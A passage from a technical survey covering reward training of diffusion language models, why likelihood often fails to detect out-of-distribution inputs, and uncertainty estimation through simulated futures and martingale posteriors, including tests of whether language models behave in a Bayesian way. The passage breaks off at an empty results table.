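Lowering an upper bound from −8 to −9 may leave the log-likelihood at −10, but lowering the bound to −20 forces the log-likelihood to fall too. Because the upper bound is hard to estimate from a few masked copies, the best version of SPG penalises an equal mixture of the upper and lower bounds, which gives up the strict guarantee.

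The researchers tested this on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. GSM8K contains school maths problems, MATH500 contains harder ones, and Countdown has puzzles in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over three answer lengths, for different ways of treating answers with negative advantages.

| Treatment | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
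|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 77.4 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 68.8 |
| Lower the ELBO | 80.9 | 37.4 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
| Lower the upper bound | 81.6 | 36.7 | 69.3 | 86.1 |
| Lower the mixture | 83.1 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |

Lowering the ELBO of bad answers worked much better than ignoring them, even though it isn't guaranteed to lower their likelihood, and the mixture added another 1 to 8 points. The choice of masked copies could matter more. LLaDA writes in blocks from left to right, and SPG masks answers in the same pattern. With purely random masks, the version that uses only the upper bound fell from 69.3% to 45.4% on Countdown.

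With 256-token answers, SPG raised the best earlier accuracy from 82.5% to 86.1% on GSM8K, from 37.4% to 40.0% on MATH500, from 52.3% to 70.7% on Countdown and from 67.0% to 94.0% on Sudoku. Before reward training, the model scored 77.2%, 32.4%, 16.8% and 27.7% on these benchmarks, in the same order. The researchers used test accuracy to choose which saved version of each model to report, which tends to inflate scores. Raajesh, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models*, ran SPG's public code and got 83.9% on GSM8K, which would reduce the gain there from 3.6 points to 1.4. The benchmarks measure only accuracy, so a model could score well and still be far from the posterior p*.

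### Large models and training collapse

Importance weights depend on the difference between two log-likelihoods, so some of the ELBO's error can cancel. If the bound is 3 nats too low for both the old and the new model, the weight is correct. If it is 3 nats too low for the old model but only 2 for the new one, the weight is too high by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

*LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used such approximate weights to train models with 16 billion and 100 billion parameters. The method joins a partly masked copy of an answer to a clean copy and restricts which parts of the text each block can see, so that one pass through the model gives the predictions for every block at a given masking rate. The logarithm of the weight is the change in log-probability from the old model to the new one, summed over all blocks and a few masking rates.

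In its slower, more accurate mode, the 100-billion-parameter LLaDA2.1 model averaged 73.5 on 33 benchmarks, compared with 72.4 for its predecessor, LLaDA2.0. The smaller model improved from 63.4 to 63.9. These results show that ELBO-based reward training is feasible at 100 billion parameters, but not how much it contributed to the improvement, because LLaDA2.1 also gained the ability to revise tokens it has already written.

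In *GDSD*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (May 2026) traced the bias of ELBO-based methods to two sources. One is the gap between the bound and the likelihood. The other is the mismatch, described earlier, between the ELBO's random order and the order in which the sampler reveals tokens. Because of this mismatch, even an exact likelihood for random order would give the wrong importance weights. Tang and colleagues warn that these errors can make training collapse, but they cite earlier experiments as evidence of the collapse.

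*DARE* (2026) compared several methods and found that one ELBO-based method, BGPO, collapsed late in training on maths problems. It attributes the fragility of such methods mainly to noise from using too few masked copies. This noise is a separate problem from bias, and more computation can reduce it.

Training can also collapse when a model's own answers are grouped with external answers that earn much higher rewards. *Beyond On-Policy Exploration* (2026) trained a diffusion language model on Sudoku with four of the model's own answers and two such external answers in each group. If the model's answers earn 0.1 each and the external ones earn 1, for example, the group average is 0.4 and every answer from the model has a negative advantage. The model's answers became shorter and shorter until training collapsed. Processing the two sets of rewards separately kept training stable.

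### Estimators for image models

ELBO-based training has worked better for images. In *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied the training loss, the likelihood estimator and the sampler separately. They trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, which checks whether images contain the requested objects in the right arrangement.

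The choice of loss hardly mattered. With an ELBO and a deterministic sampler, four different losses all reached scores between 0.94 and 0.96. The best recipe took the model from 0.24 to 0.95 in 90 GPU-hours, about 4.7 times faster than FlowGRPO, an earlier method that estimates likelihoods from the whole denoising path. The starting score of 0.24 was measured without guidance, which alone raises the untrained model's score to 0.63.

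Much of the speed-up comes from the sampler, although Choi and colleagues conclude that the likelihood estimator matters most. With a random sampler, training with the ELBO was only 1.24 times faster than FlowGRPO. The deterministic sampler needs about 10 steps per image instead of 40, but it doesn't work with path-based estimates because its steps have no probability density. The ELBO needs only the finished image, so it works with any sampler.

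Choi and colleagues tried six versions of the ELBO. Two used the weighting of noise levels that makes the ELBO a true lower bound, and both failed to train well. The other four gave stable training, even with a single random noise level per image, although their weightings generally don't bound the image's log-likelihood. A good training signal can therefore be a poor estimate of the likelihood that Bayes' rule needs.

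### Gradients over the denoising path

Policy gradients can be exact without the likelihood of the final output. Suppose two denoising paths lead to the same text, with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The gradient of the text's likelihood is

∇(p₁ + p₂) = p₁ ∇log p₁ + p₂ ∇log p₂,

which is what we get on average by sampling a path and using the gradient of that path's log-probability alone. The sum over paths never has to be computed. The path's log-probability is a sum over denoising steps, and the network gives each term directly.

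The gradient is exact only if this sum includes every random choice, even the choice of which positions to reveal. Suppose a model gets 80% of its answers right when it reveals its working first, and 40% when it reveals the answer first. Revealing the working first more often would improve the reward even if the token predictions stayed the same. Raajesh and colleagues construct a case in which the token terms alone give a zero gradient along a direction that improves the reward.

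A fixed rule for choosing positions doesn't avoid this problem. The replay method of Turok and colleagues gives the exact likelihood under such a rule, but a small change to the weights can alter the order of positions and make the likelihood jump, which an ordinary gradient misses. Raajesh and colleagues instead choose positions at random, favouring those where the network is more confident, so that each choice has a probability they can differentiate.

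The exact gradient takes a lot of computation because it needs a separate network pass for each denoising step. *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* (Kunde, Doudi and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of steps at 100 to 1,000. ELBO-based methods can work with as few as four masked copies.

Practical path-based methods therefore give up exactness again. Kunde and colleagues treat the chosen positions as fixed and use only the steps where the network is most uncertain. With 384 GPU-hours per run, 8 steps gave 86.0% on GSM8K with 256-token answers, while 4 and 16 steps both gave 83.4%. More steps improve each gradient but leave time for fewer updates. To estimate how much the later steps helped, their method also compares the final reward with the reward for filling in all remaining masks at once. This raised the best Countdown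 score from 82.4% to 85.2% but lowered the best GSM8K score from 86.1% to 85.0%.

Raajesh and colleagues keep the position terms but merge denoising steps into 32 segments and evaluate 12 of them. With 128-token answers, their method got 81.0% on GSM8K, compared with 78.0% without the position terms and 78.5% for SPG. It ran fewer updates per hour than SPG (290 versus 360) but reached SPG's final accuracy in 15 hours instead of 18.

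### Training towards the posterior directly

Tang and colleagues avoid the likelihood of whole answers by using the formula for the posterior. If the ideal model is the old one reweighted by exp(ψA), where A is the advantage and ψ sets the strength of the update, the same reweighting applies to its predictions for a partly masked answer. Their method, GDSD, works as follows, leaving out an optional penalty for moving away from the original model:

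1. Sample answers with the usual sampler and compute their advantages.
2. Mask some of the tokens in each answer at random.
3. Compute the log-probability that the old and new networks give to the hidden tokens.
4. Train the new network so that the difference between the two is close to ψA.

With ψ = 2, the target is 1 nat above the old value for an answer with an advantage of 0.5, and 1 nat below it for an answer with an advantage of −0.5. The squared error has zero gradient once the difference reaches its target, so bad answers need no separate bound. The method uses no importance weights, so the sampler doesn't need to match the ELBO's random order.

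GDSD is still approximate. It drops the normalising constant that the exact target includes for each masked text, though one version compensates by subtracting the average log-probability over the vocabulary at each position. The network also predicts each hidden token separately, so it can't always represent the exact target when the reward depends on how the tokens fit together.

The largest gains were on Dream-7B, another masked diffusion model. The table shows the best accuracy across three answer lengths. Both teams compared their results with the same scores from ESPO, an earlier ELBO-based method.

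| Training on Dream-7B | Sudoku | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 17.4 |
| ESPO | 72.3 | 68.8 |
| Kunde and colleagues, selected denoising steps | 90.6 | 82.4 |
| GDSD, with average subtracted | 91.7 | 84.8 |

The two newer methods did about equally well, and gaps of one or two points between separate experiments could easily come from other differences in training. On LLaDA-8B, GDSD's average gains over the best ELBO-based methods were a smaller 0.6 to 5 points, and subtracting the average sometimes lowered accuracy. The accuracy lost by using ELBO-based training can therefore be large on one model and very small on another.

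## Why likelihood often fails to detect anomalies

A hospital might want a warning when a scan looks unlike anything its diagnostic software was trained on. Such an input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD), meaning it comes from a different distribution than the training data. If a generative model can score, we can train it on normal data, compute the likelihood of each new input, and flag those whose likelihood falls below some threshold. Bishop proposed this simple test in 1994, but it can fail badly even when the likelihoods are exact.

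Researchers usually rate detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a likelihood test, this is the probability that a randomly chosen normal input has a higher likelihood than a randomly chosen OOD input. A perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. A value near 0 means OOD inputs nearly always have the higher likelihood.

### The likelihood paradox

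In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) reported the best-known failure. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then scored photographs of house numbers from SVHN. The house numbers had a higher likelihood than new CIFAR-10 images, at 2.39 bits per dimension compared with 3.46 (fewer bits mean higher likelihood). Over 3,072 dimensions, the difference is about 3,300 bits per image.

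An autoregressive model and a VAE behaved the same way. Glow also gave a higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing when trained on clothing, and to house numbers than to faces when trained on faces. The likelihood gap between house numbers and CIFAR-10 images was present throughout training, and averaging the likelihoods of five models hardly changed it. Yet the model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything that looks like a house number.

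Kim and Yoon (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.026 for a different flow on the same two datasets in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*. Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would raise this to 0.974. But a flow trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 images low likelihoods, so the same change would lower its AUROC from 0.997 to 0.003.

### Dense regions that hold almost no probability

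The densest region of a distribution can contain almost none of its samples. In a standard Gaussian, the log-density at a point x is a constant minus ‖x‖²/2, where ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin. Each squared coordinate averages 1, so in 1,000 dimensions a typical sample has ‖x‖² close to 1,000. The log-density is therefore about 500 nats higher at the origin than at a typical sample.

Samples almost never fall near the origin because the region around it has so little volume. A sample's typical distance from the origin is √1,000, or about 32. At half that distance, the density is e³⁷⁵ times as high, but a ball of half the radius has only 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the volume, which is about e⁻⁶⁹³. The loss of volume outweighs the gain in density by a factor of e³¹⁸, and the probability that a sample falls inside the smaller ball is below 10⁻¹³⁸. Nearly all samples lie in a thin shell at distances between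 29 and 34.

This shell is the Gaussian's *typical set*. In general, the typical set contains the outcomes for which −log p(x) is close to its average, the *entropy*. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) suggests that the paradox arises because OOD images can have a high density while lying outside the typical set. For example, a model of clothing images gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested but never generated one.

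This problem remains even when the probabilities are exact. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads. That sequence comes up about once in 10⁴⁶ attempts, and almost every sequence that does come up has around 100 tails. A language model can likewise give its highest probabilities to texts that it almost never writes.

### Simple images get high likelihoods

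The typical set explains how an unusual image can have a high density, but not why images of house numbers do. Nalisnick and colleagues found that SVHN, the dataset of house numbers, "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, meaning that its pixel values have about the same averages as CIFAR-10's but vary less around them.

Suppose normal data follow a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, and OOD data follow a Gaussian with the same mean but a variance of 0.8. The average of ‖x‖²/2 is 1,536 for normal data and 1,229 for OOD data, so a perfect model of the normal data gives the OOD data log-densities that are 307 nats higher on average. In the real datasets, the pixel variance of the OOD data was 11% to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. An approximate calculation with these variances predicted that a restricted type of flow would also give the OOD data higher log-densities on average, whatever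 its weights.

The explanation also predicts that lower contrast should raise the likelihood. Moving all pixel values towards mid-grey raised it for both datasets. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

Kim and Yoon use a more general formula from earlier work. If P is the distribution of normal data, Q is the distribution of OOD data, and the model represents P perfectly, then

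E_P[log p(x)] − E_Q[log p(x)] = KL(Q ‖ P) + H(Q) − H(P),

where H is the entropy. The left-hand side has to be positive for normal data to get the higher likelihood on average. The KL divergence is never negative and grows as the distributions become more different, but a large enough drop in entropy outweighs it. In the Gaussian example, the KL divergence is 36 nats and the OOD entropy is 343 nats lower, which gives the same gap of −307.

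Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding random noise to the house numbers. The AUROC rose from almost 0 to almost 1 once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Such faint noise doesn't change what an image shows, so the likelihood must depend heavily on fine texture.

Diffusion models show a similar pattern. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024), Karczewski and colleagues designed an algorithm that generates images from the regions of highest density. To their surprise, the images looked like cartoons. This fits the entropy explanation, since cartoons have large flat areas and little texture. The researchers concluded that aiming for the highest density is undesirable for image quality.

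### Density depends on the coordinates

Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre, and the side length x has density 2x. A 0.1-metre cube then has density 0.2 and a 0.9-metre cube has density 1.8, so judged by density, the small cube looks nine times more unusual. If the factory records the volume x³ instead, we divide each density by 3x², the rate at which volume changes with length. The small cube now has density 6.7 and the large one 0.74, so the large cube looks nine times more unusual. The ranking reverses even though the cubes and their probabilities are the same and each measurement can be computed from the other.

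Le Lan and Dinh show in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) that a density threshold flags different inputs depending on how the data is represented, such as which colour encoding an image uses. A density threshold therefore can't define what an anomaly is, even in low dimensions and with a perfect model. They conclude that detectors need explicit prior knowledge about which differences matter.

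Bayes' rule avoids this problem because it compares the same data under two hypotheses, so a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. The paradox comes from comparing different images under a single model. In the experiments of Nalisnick and colleagues, a Glow model trained on house numbers encoded new house-number images in 2.06 bits per dimension, while one trained on CIFAR-10 needed 2.39. Comparing the two models therefore favours the right one by about 1,000 bits for an average house-number image. A hospital usually can't make this comparison, because nobody has a model of anomalies that haven't appeared yet.

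### Repairs and their results

A *typicality test* flags inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. Nalisnick and colleagues estimate the entropy by averaging −log p(x) over the training data. They then compute the same average for a batch of new inputs and flag the batch if the two averages differ by more than a threshold. They set the threshold using normal data that the model didn't train on. Larger batches make the test more sensitive, because averaging M inputs reduces the noise by a factor of √M.

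With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, with false alarms on about 1% of normal batches. With Glow trained on faces, the test failed to detect CIFAR-10 images, because their likelihoods had almost the same range as those of new faces. No threshold on the likelihood can separate two datasets that overlap this much, however large the batch.

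Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object more broadly in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that what counts as typical depends on which property we check. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, a point whose coordinates are all 1 lies exactly at the typical distance, so it passes the test. But its coordinates average 1, while those of a real sample almost always average between −0.1 and 0.1. A test that checked the average instead of the distance would therefore flag this point and pass the origin, whose coordinates average 0.

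A *likelihood ratio* test compares the main model with a second model of general background properties. *OOD Detection with Immature Models* (Montazeran and Köthe, 2025) explains that the second model trains on copies of the normal data with enough random changes to destroy the objects in them. A simple image should get a high likelihood from both models, so dividing one likelihood by the other removes much of the advantage of simplicity. The ratio also doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. However, the background model serves as the alternative hypothesis, and real anomalies may look nothing like its samples.

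A *complexity correction* uses an ordinary image compressor, such as PNG, in place of the second model. Suppose a photograph takes 3.5 bits per dimension under the model and 6 with the compressor, while an image of a house number takes 2.4 and 4. The model saves 2.5 bits per dimension on the photograph but only 1.6 on the house number, so the house number now looks more unusual.

Kim and Yoon compared these repairs using one type of flow. The table shows some of their AUROC values, with the training dataset named first and the OOD dataset second. CelebA contains images of faces, MNIST handwritten digits, and FashionMNIST clothing.

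| Method | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CelebA | CelebA, CIFAR-10 | MNIST, FashionMNIST | SVHN, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Typicality | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.96 |
| Complexity correction | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| Similarity to training images | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

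Every repair improves on plain likelihood for the famous pair in the first column, but each does worse on at least one other pair. The typicality test gets 0.36 on faces because their likelihoods tend to be closer to the CIFAR-10 average than those of CIFAR-10 images are. Plain likelihood detects clothing almost perfectly, but the likelihood ratio is nearly always wrong on it. Someone who knew which anomalies to expect could choose a suitable repair, but a general-purpose detector is mainly useful when the anomalies aren't known in advance.

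The score in the last row doesn't use the flow. It measures how similar an input is to the closest training image, using features from a classifier trained on a large collection of labelled photographs. Kim and Yoon use this similarity in their own method, SPEM, which adds more noise to less similar inputs before scoring them. SPEM gets 0.99 on the first pair, but similarity alone does at least as well on nine of the ten pairs they tested. SPEM works about as well when the flow receives the noise without the image, so most of its success must come from the similarity.

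Kim and Yoon argue that the likelihood still helps when similarity is a weak signal. They replaced the real similarities with artificial ones that had an AUROC of about 0.76 on their own, and SPEM raised this to between 0.78 and 0.82. But the flow in this test was trained on house numbers, and its likelihood alone gets above 0.99 on the same pairs, so the test only shows that the likelihood is useful where it already works well.

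Montazeran and Köthe compute the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to each layer's weights and flag inputs whose gradients are unusual in size. This size measures how strongly an input would change the model. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the method gives an AUROC of 0.82 for single house numbers and above 0.99 for batches of five, but only 0.41 for single faces. Stopping training after 100 of 250 passes through the data raised the values for single images to 0.87 and 0.54. They tried several stopping points and seem to have reported the best one, which makes early stopping look better than it would be in practice. Even so, the fully trained model detected anomalies less well in these tests, although it had learned the distribution better.

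Probabilistic circuits allow a more detailed test, because each internal node computes the probability of some subset of the variables. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, average these probabilities over a batch and compare them with the averages that the circuit predicts. The circuit can compute its predictions exactly, so the test needs no extra normal data to set its threshold.

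The results are detection rates at a target false-alarm rate of 5%, rather than AUROC. On five tabular datasets, the test detected 72% of out-of-distribution batches of ten, compared with 28% for the likelihood of the whole input. For single inputs it detected only 4%, which is no better than chance. The test also detects the circuit's own errors, which causes false alarms when batches are large. With batches of 1,000, it flagged 18% of normal tabular batches and 82% of normal batches of full-resolution handwritten digits.

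### Detectors that only need samples or a denoiser

Since exact likelihoods help so little in detecting anomalous images, a model that can't score may be at less of a disadvantage in this task than in Bayesian inference. A diffusion model can add noise to an image, remove the noise, and measure how much the result differs from the original. A large *reconstruction error* suggests that the image is unlike the training data. Reconstruction error is closely related to likelihood, because the ELBO of a diffusion model is a weighted sum of such errors.

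Li and colleagues tested this idea on a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects. They used the model's denoising loss to rate each image. This worked reasonably well for photographs of plants and animals from another collection, but it failed completely for close-ups of textures. The model often restored the textures accurately even though it had never trained on them. A good denoiser can evidently learn general rules about edges and patterns that apply to unfamiliar images.

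With a GAN, we could search for the generated image closest to the input. Friedman and Weiss's experiments suggest that this would cause many false alarms, because their search often failed to find a good match even for training images.

If the inputs arrive in batches, we can compare them directly with samples from the model. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) measures whether items within each set resemble each other more than they resemble items in the other set. In the comparison by Bhumika K and colleagues, MMD used only samples from the circuit. It detected 68% of OOD batches of ten on the tabular data, almost as many as the test on internal nodes, while exact likelihood detected 28%. With batches of 100, MMD detected 98% and likelihood 54%. But MMD was also more sensitive to errors in the model, with false alarms on 81% of normal batches of 1,000.

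Feature similarity, the most accurate method in Kim and Yoon's comparison, needs only examples of normal data. But their image pairs may be unusually easy for this method, because the classifier that supplies the features has learned to recognise a wide range of objects. Li and colleagues trained a smaller classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and used its features to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.54, because the classifier had not been trained to tell dogs from cats.

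### The wrong question, or the wrong data?

Li and colleagues argue that better models won't solve the problem because the likelihood gives the probability density of an input under the distribution of normal data, while detecting anomalies requires the probability that the input came from some other distribution. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x), which p(x) alone doesn't determine.

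Their simplest example has normal data from a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD data from a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. The best model of the normal data has mean 0. It gives −2 and 2 the same likelihood, although values around −2 are almost always normal, and its AUROC is 0.86. A model with a mean far below zero fits the normal data terribly, but it gives larger values lower likelihoods, which ranks the inputs in the best possible order and raises the AUROC to 0.92.

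Likelihood can also mislead when a model learns more detail than the task needs. Suppose half of the training images show dogs of 1,000 breeds and half show cats of 10 breeds. A model that learns the frequency of every breed gives each dog breed one hundredth the probability of each cat breed, so dogs look much more unusual than cats, even though breed is irrelevant to detecting animals that are neither. A language model has the same problem when many wordings share one meaning.

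However, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) found in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* that plain likelihood works well on most tabular datasets. They trained a simple flow on half of the normal records in each of 47 standard datasets and tested it on the other half together with all the anomalies. Its average AUROC was 0.86, while the best of the 13 other detectors they tried averaged 0.84. The flow did worse than chance (an AUROC of 0.5) on only one dataset, on yeast proteins, where it scored 0.47. Eight of the other detectors also did worse than chance on that dataset.

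Their formal definition of the paradox is strict. It requires most other detectors to beat the likelihood, each by more than 0.3 in their main analysis. The largest margin on any dataset was 0.17, so no dataset could have met the definition. They also chose each method's settings to maximise its average AUROC on these same datasets, which makes all the averages somewhat optimistic. But few AUROC values were below 0.5, a result that doesn't depend on the definition and is very different from the results for images.

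Kim and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, and small differences in entropy add up over many dimensions. Columns in a table also tend to be less strongly related than neighbouring pixels. To test the first, they reduced images to a smaller number of roughly independent components. For a flow trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 0.08 with 1,024 components to 0.35 with 30. This supports their explanation, but 0.35 is still worse than chance, so the number of dimensions can't be the only cause.

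The two positions are compatible. Li and colleagues show that a density threshold can't work for every kind of anomaly, and Kim and colleagues show that it often works well enough for the anomalies in common tabular benchmarks. The people who design a table may also supply some of the prior knowledge that Le Lan and Dinh ask for, because they choose columns that matter to them, whereas nobody chooses an image's individual pixels for their meaning.

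However, likelihood can also fail on tabular data. Bhumika K and colleagues trained each circuit on one class of records and treated the other classes as OOD. At a false-alarm rate of about 5%, the likelihood detected only 9% of single OOD records. A record from another class can have ordinary values in every column, which makes a likelihood test much less useful than it is for finding a faulty sensor reading.

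## Uncertainty estimates from samples

Suppose a model gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads. The coin may be fair, or it may have the same face on both sides, and the training data doesn't show which face. The next flip is equally uncertain in both cases, but one look at the two-faced coin would make every later flip predictable. Uncertainty that more data or knowledge would reduce, as with the two-faced coin, is called *epistemic uncertainty*. The rest, often called *aleatoric uncertainty*, is randomness in the outcome itself, as with the fair coin.

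Sampling the next flip many times can't distinguish the fair coin from the two-faced coin, because half the samples are heads for either one. Sampling two flips in a row can, if the model draws the second flip given the first, because the flips match half the time for the fair coin and always for the two-faced coin. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) point out in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that, in general, samples of whole sequences determine a model's epistemic uncertainty, but samples of a single next outcome don't.

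Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn this into a training method. They collect two independent answers to each question and train a model to predict the second answer after seeing the first. If the first answer improves the prediction of the second, the model was missing something about the question. For a calibrated model, the variance of the true probability of an answer y around the model's estimate is

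p(y) × (p(y again | y) − p(y)).

Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with equal probability. The model predicts heads with probability 0.5, and after seeing one head it predicts another with probability 0.68. The variance of the coin's bias is therefore 0.5 × (0.68 − 0.5) = 0.09. The standard deviation is 0.3, which is the distance of both possible biases from 0.5. If the coin is known to be fair, the first flip doesn't change the prediction for the second, so the variance is zero.

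The two answers have to be independent. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) makes the same point about regression, showing that a model trained on data with one answer per question can estimate only the total uncertainty. Ordinary web text rarely has two independent answers to exactly the same question, so this method needs specially collected data. A common alternative is to train several models and measure how much they disagree, but when Johnson and colleagues gave such an ensemble a pattern it couldn't fit, its members agreed on a wrong answer.

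### Posteriors from simulated futures

Sampling alone can produce a full Bayesian posterior if a model's predictions are coherent. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, start from the idea that we are uncertain about a quantity because we haven't seen all the data. If we had seen every outcome, we could compute the quantity, so they simulate the missing outcomes.

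Suppose a treatment has succeeded in 7 of 10 trials, and every success rate was equally plausible beforehand. After s successes in n trials, Bayes' rule gives the next trial a success probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is 8/12 here. The simulation works as follows:

1. Draw the next outcome, with probability 8/12 of success.
2. Add it to the record as if it were real. The next success probability is then 9/13 after a success and 8/13 after a failure.
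3. Continue for thousands of trials and note the overall share of successes.
4. Return to the real record of 10 trials and repeat.

The share of successes settles at a different value in each simulated future. Across many futures, these values follow a Beta(8, 4) distribution, with mean 0.67 and standard deviation 0.13. This distribution is the exact posterior for the success rate, even though we never scored any evidence or hypothesis. If we skipped step 2, every future would settle at 0.67, and the result would show no epistemic uncertainty.

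With 700 successes in 1,000 trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is 0.70, so a single trial is about as unpredictable as before. But the standard deviation across futures falls to 0.014, about one ninth of its earlier value.

The method works because simulated data doesn't change the prediction on average. In the example, 8/12 × 9/13 + 4/12 × 8/13 is again 8/12. A sequence of predictions with this property is a *martingale*. Doob proved in 1949 that such predictions converge, and that for a Bayesian model their limits follow the posterior. Fong and colleagues drop the requirement that the predictions come from a prior and a likelihood. For any prediction rule that converges suitably, they call the distribution of the limits a *martingale posterior*.

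A model is *exchangeable* if it gives a set of observations the same probability in any order. By a theorem of de Finetti, an exchangeable model makes the same predictions as Bayesian inference with some prior. Exchangeability implies the martingale property, but *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026) proves that the reverse is false.

Even networks built for Bayesian prediction meet these conditions only approximately. TabPFN is trained on synthetic tables to predict what a Bayesian model would, and *TabMGP* (2025) uses it to simulate future observations. *PFN-TS* (2026) notes that TabPFN doesn't satisfy the martingale condition exactly, although there is evidence that its predictions still stabilize.

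### Are language models coherent?

A language model could run the same simulation with the real data in its prompt. Learning from examples in a prompt, without changing the network's weights, is called *in-context learning*. Many researchers have proposed that it is approximately Bayesian.

Falck and colleagues tested this in 2024. They gave six models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4, a series of 50 coin flips, had them generate continuations, and checked whether the models' predictions drifted by more than chance would explain in a Bayesian model. Most models passed over 25 further flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more common over 100. With numbers from a Gaussian distribution, every model shown except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on short texts about patients' symptoms and diseases.

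Such drift would matter if a company used a language model to simulate the remaining patients in a half-finished drug trial. The simulated patients contain no new evidence, so they shouldn't change the expected result. Falck and colleagues call such a change an "introspective hallucination". They also measured how much the simulated futures varied. With more real flips, this spread shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 than it should have, and with few flips GPT-3.5 was overconfident.

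Later tests found both Bayesian and non-Bayesian behaviour. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) reports that every model tested initially favoured heads. Examples then moved the predictions roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but recent flips counted more than older ones. Some discounting of older flips was sensible, because the test sequence switched from 75% heads to 25% heads halfway through.

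Discounting can ruin a martingale posterior even when the martingale property holds. Suppose a model multiplies its current probability of heads by 0.9 after each flip and adds 0.1 if the flip was heads. From 0.7, it moves to 0.73 after heads and 0.63 after tails, so the average is still 0.7. But the thousandth simulated flip has as much weight as the first, so the prediction keeps moving until it settles near 0 or 1. About 70% of the simulated futures end in nothing but heads and the rest in nothing but tails. Under the resulting posterior, the coin always lands the same way, even if thousands of real flips included both heads and tails.

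*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) compared seven open-weight models' predictions with those of the formula from the treatment example, over 100 coin flips. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 100%. Small models' predictions also depended on whether the flips arrived one message at a time or all at once.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models aren't exactly exchangeable but argue that we should measure how much this worsens their predictions. If a Bayesian model is correct, the expected extra log loss from using another predictor is the KL divergence between their predictions, added up over all steps. After 256 binary examples, the extra loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.011 bits for a 14-billion-parameter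 one. With four possible symbols, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. These figures are for predictions mixed with 1% of a uniform distribution, which prevents very large losses. The predictions were also closer to Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies in the examples, especially when there were few examples.

This is good evidence that in-context learning can predict the next outcome almost as well as Bayesian inference, but much weaker evidence that simulated futures give the right posterior. A discounting model that uses 0.99 and 0.01 in place of 0.9 and 0.1 predicts less than 0.004 bits per flip worse than someone who knows the coin's bias, yet its simulated futures still end in all heads or all tails if they run long enough. Chlon and colleagues say their experiments don't show that language models sample from a posterior.

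A similar test exists for reasoning. If a model's confidence in a claim tends to rise from 70% to 80% after reasoning about it, the model should have started at 80%. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures how well a model's initial belief predicts the change in that belief. If the model is Bayesian, the initial belief should not predict the change.

### Asking the same question repeatedly

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the simulation to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They asked a model to answer one question many times in a row, with its previous answers in view. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the average prediction drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilised. Starting with five independently sampled answers reduced the drift, as did fine-tuning the model to make its early predictions match its later ones.

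The table shows accuracy, with calibration error in brackets. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, in percentage points. TinyMMLU and ARC test academic knowledge, and CSQA tests common sense.

| Method | TinyMMLU | ARC | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|
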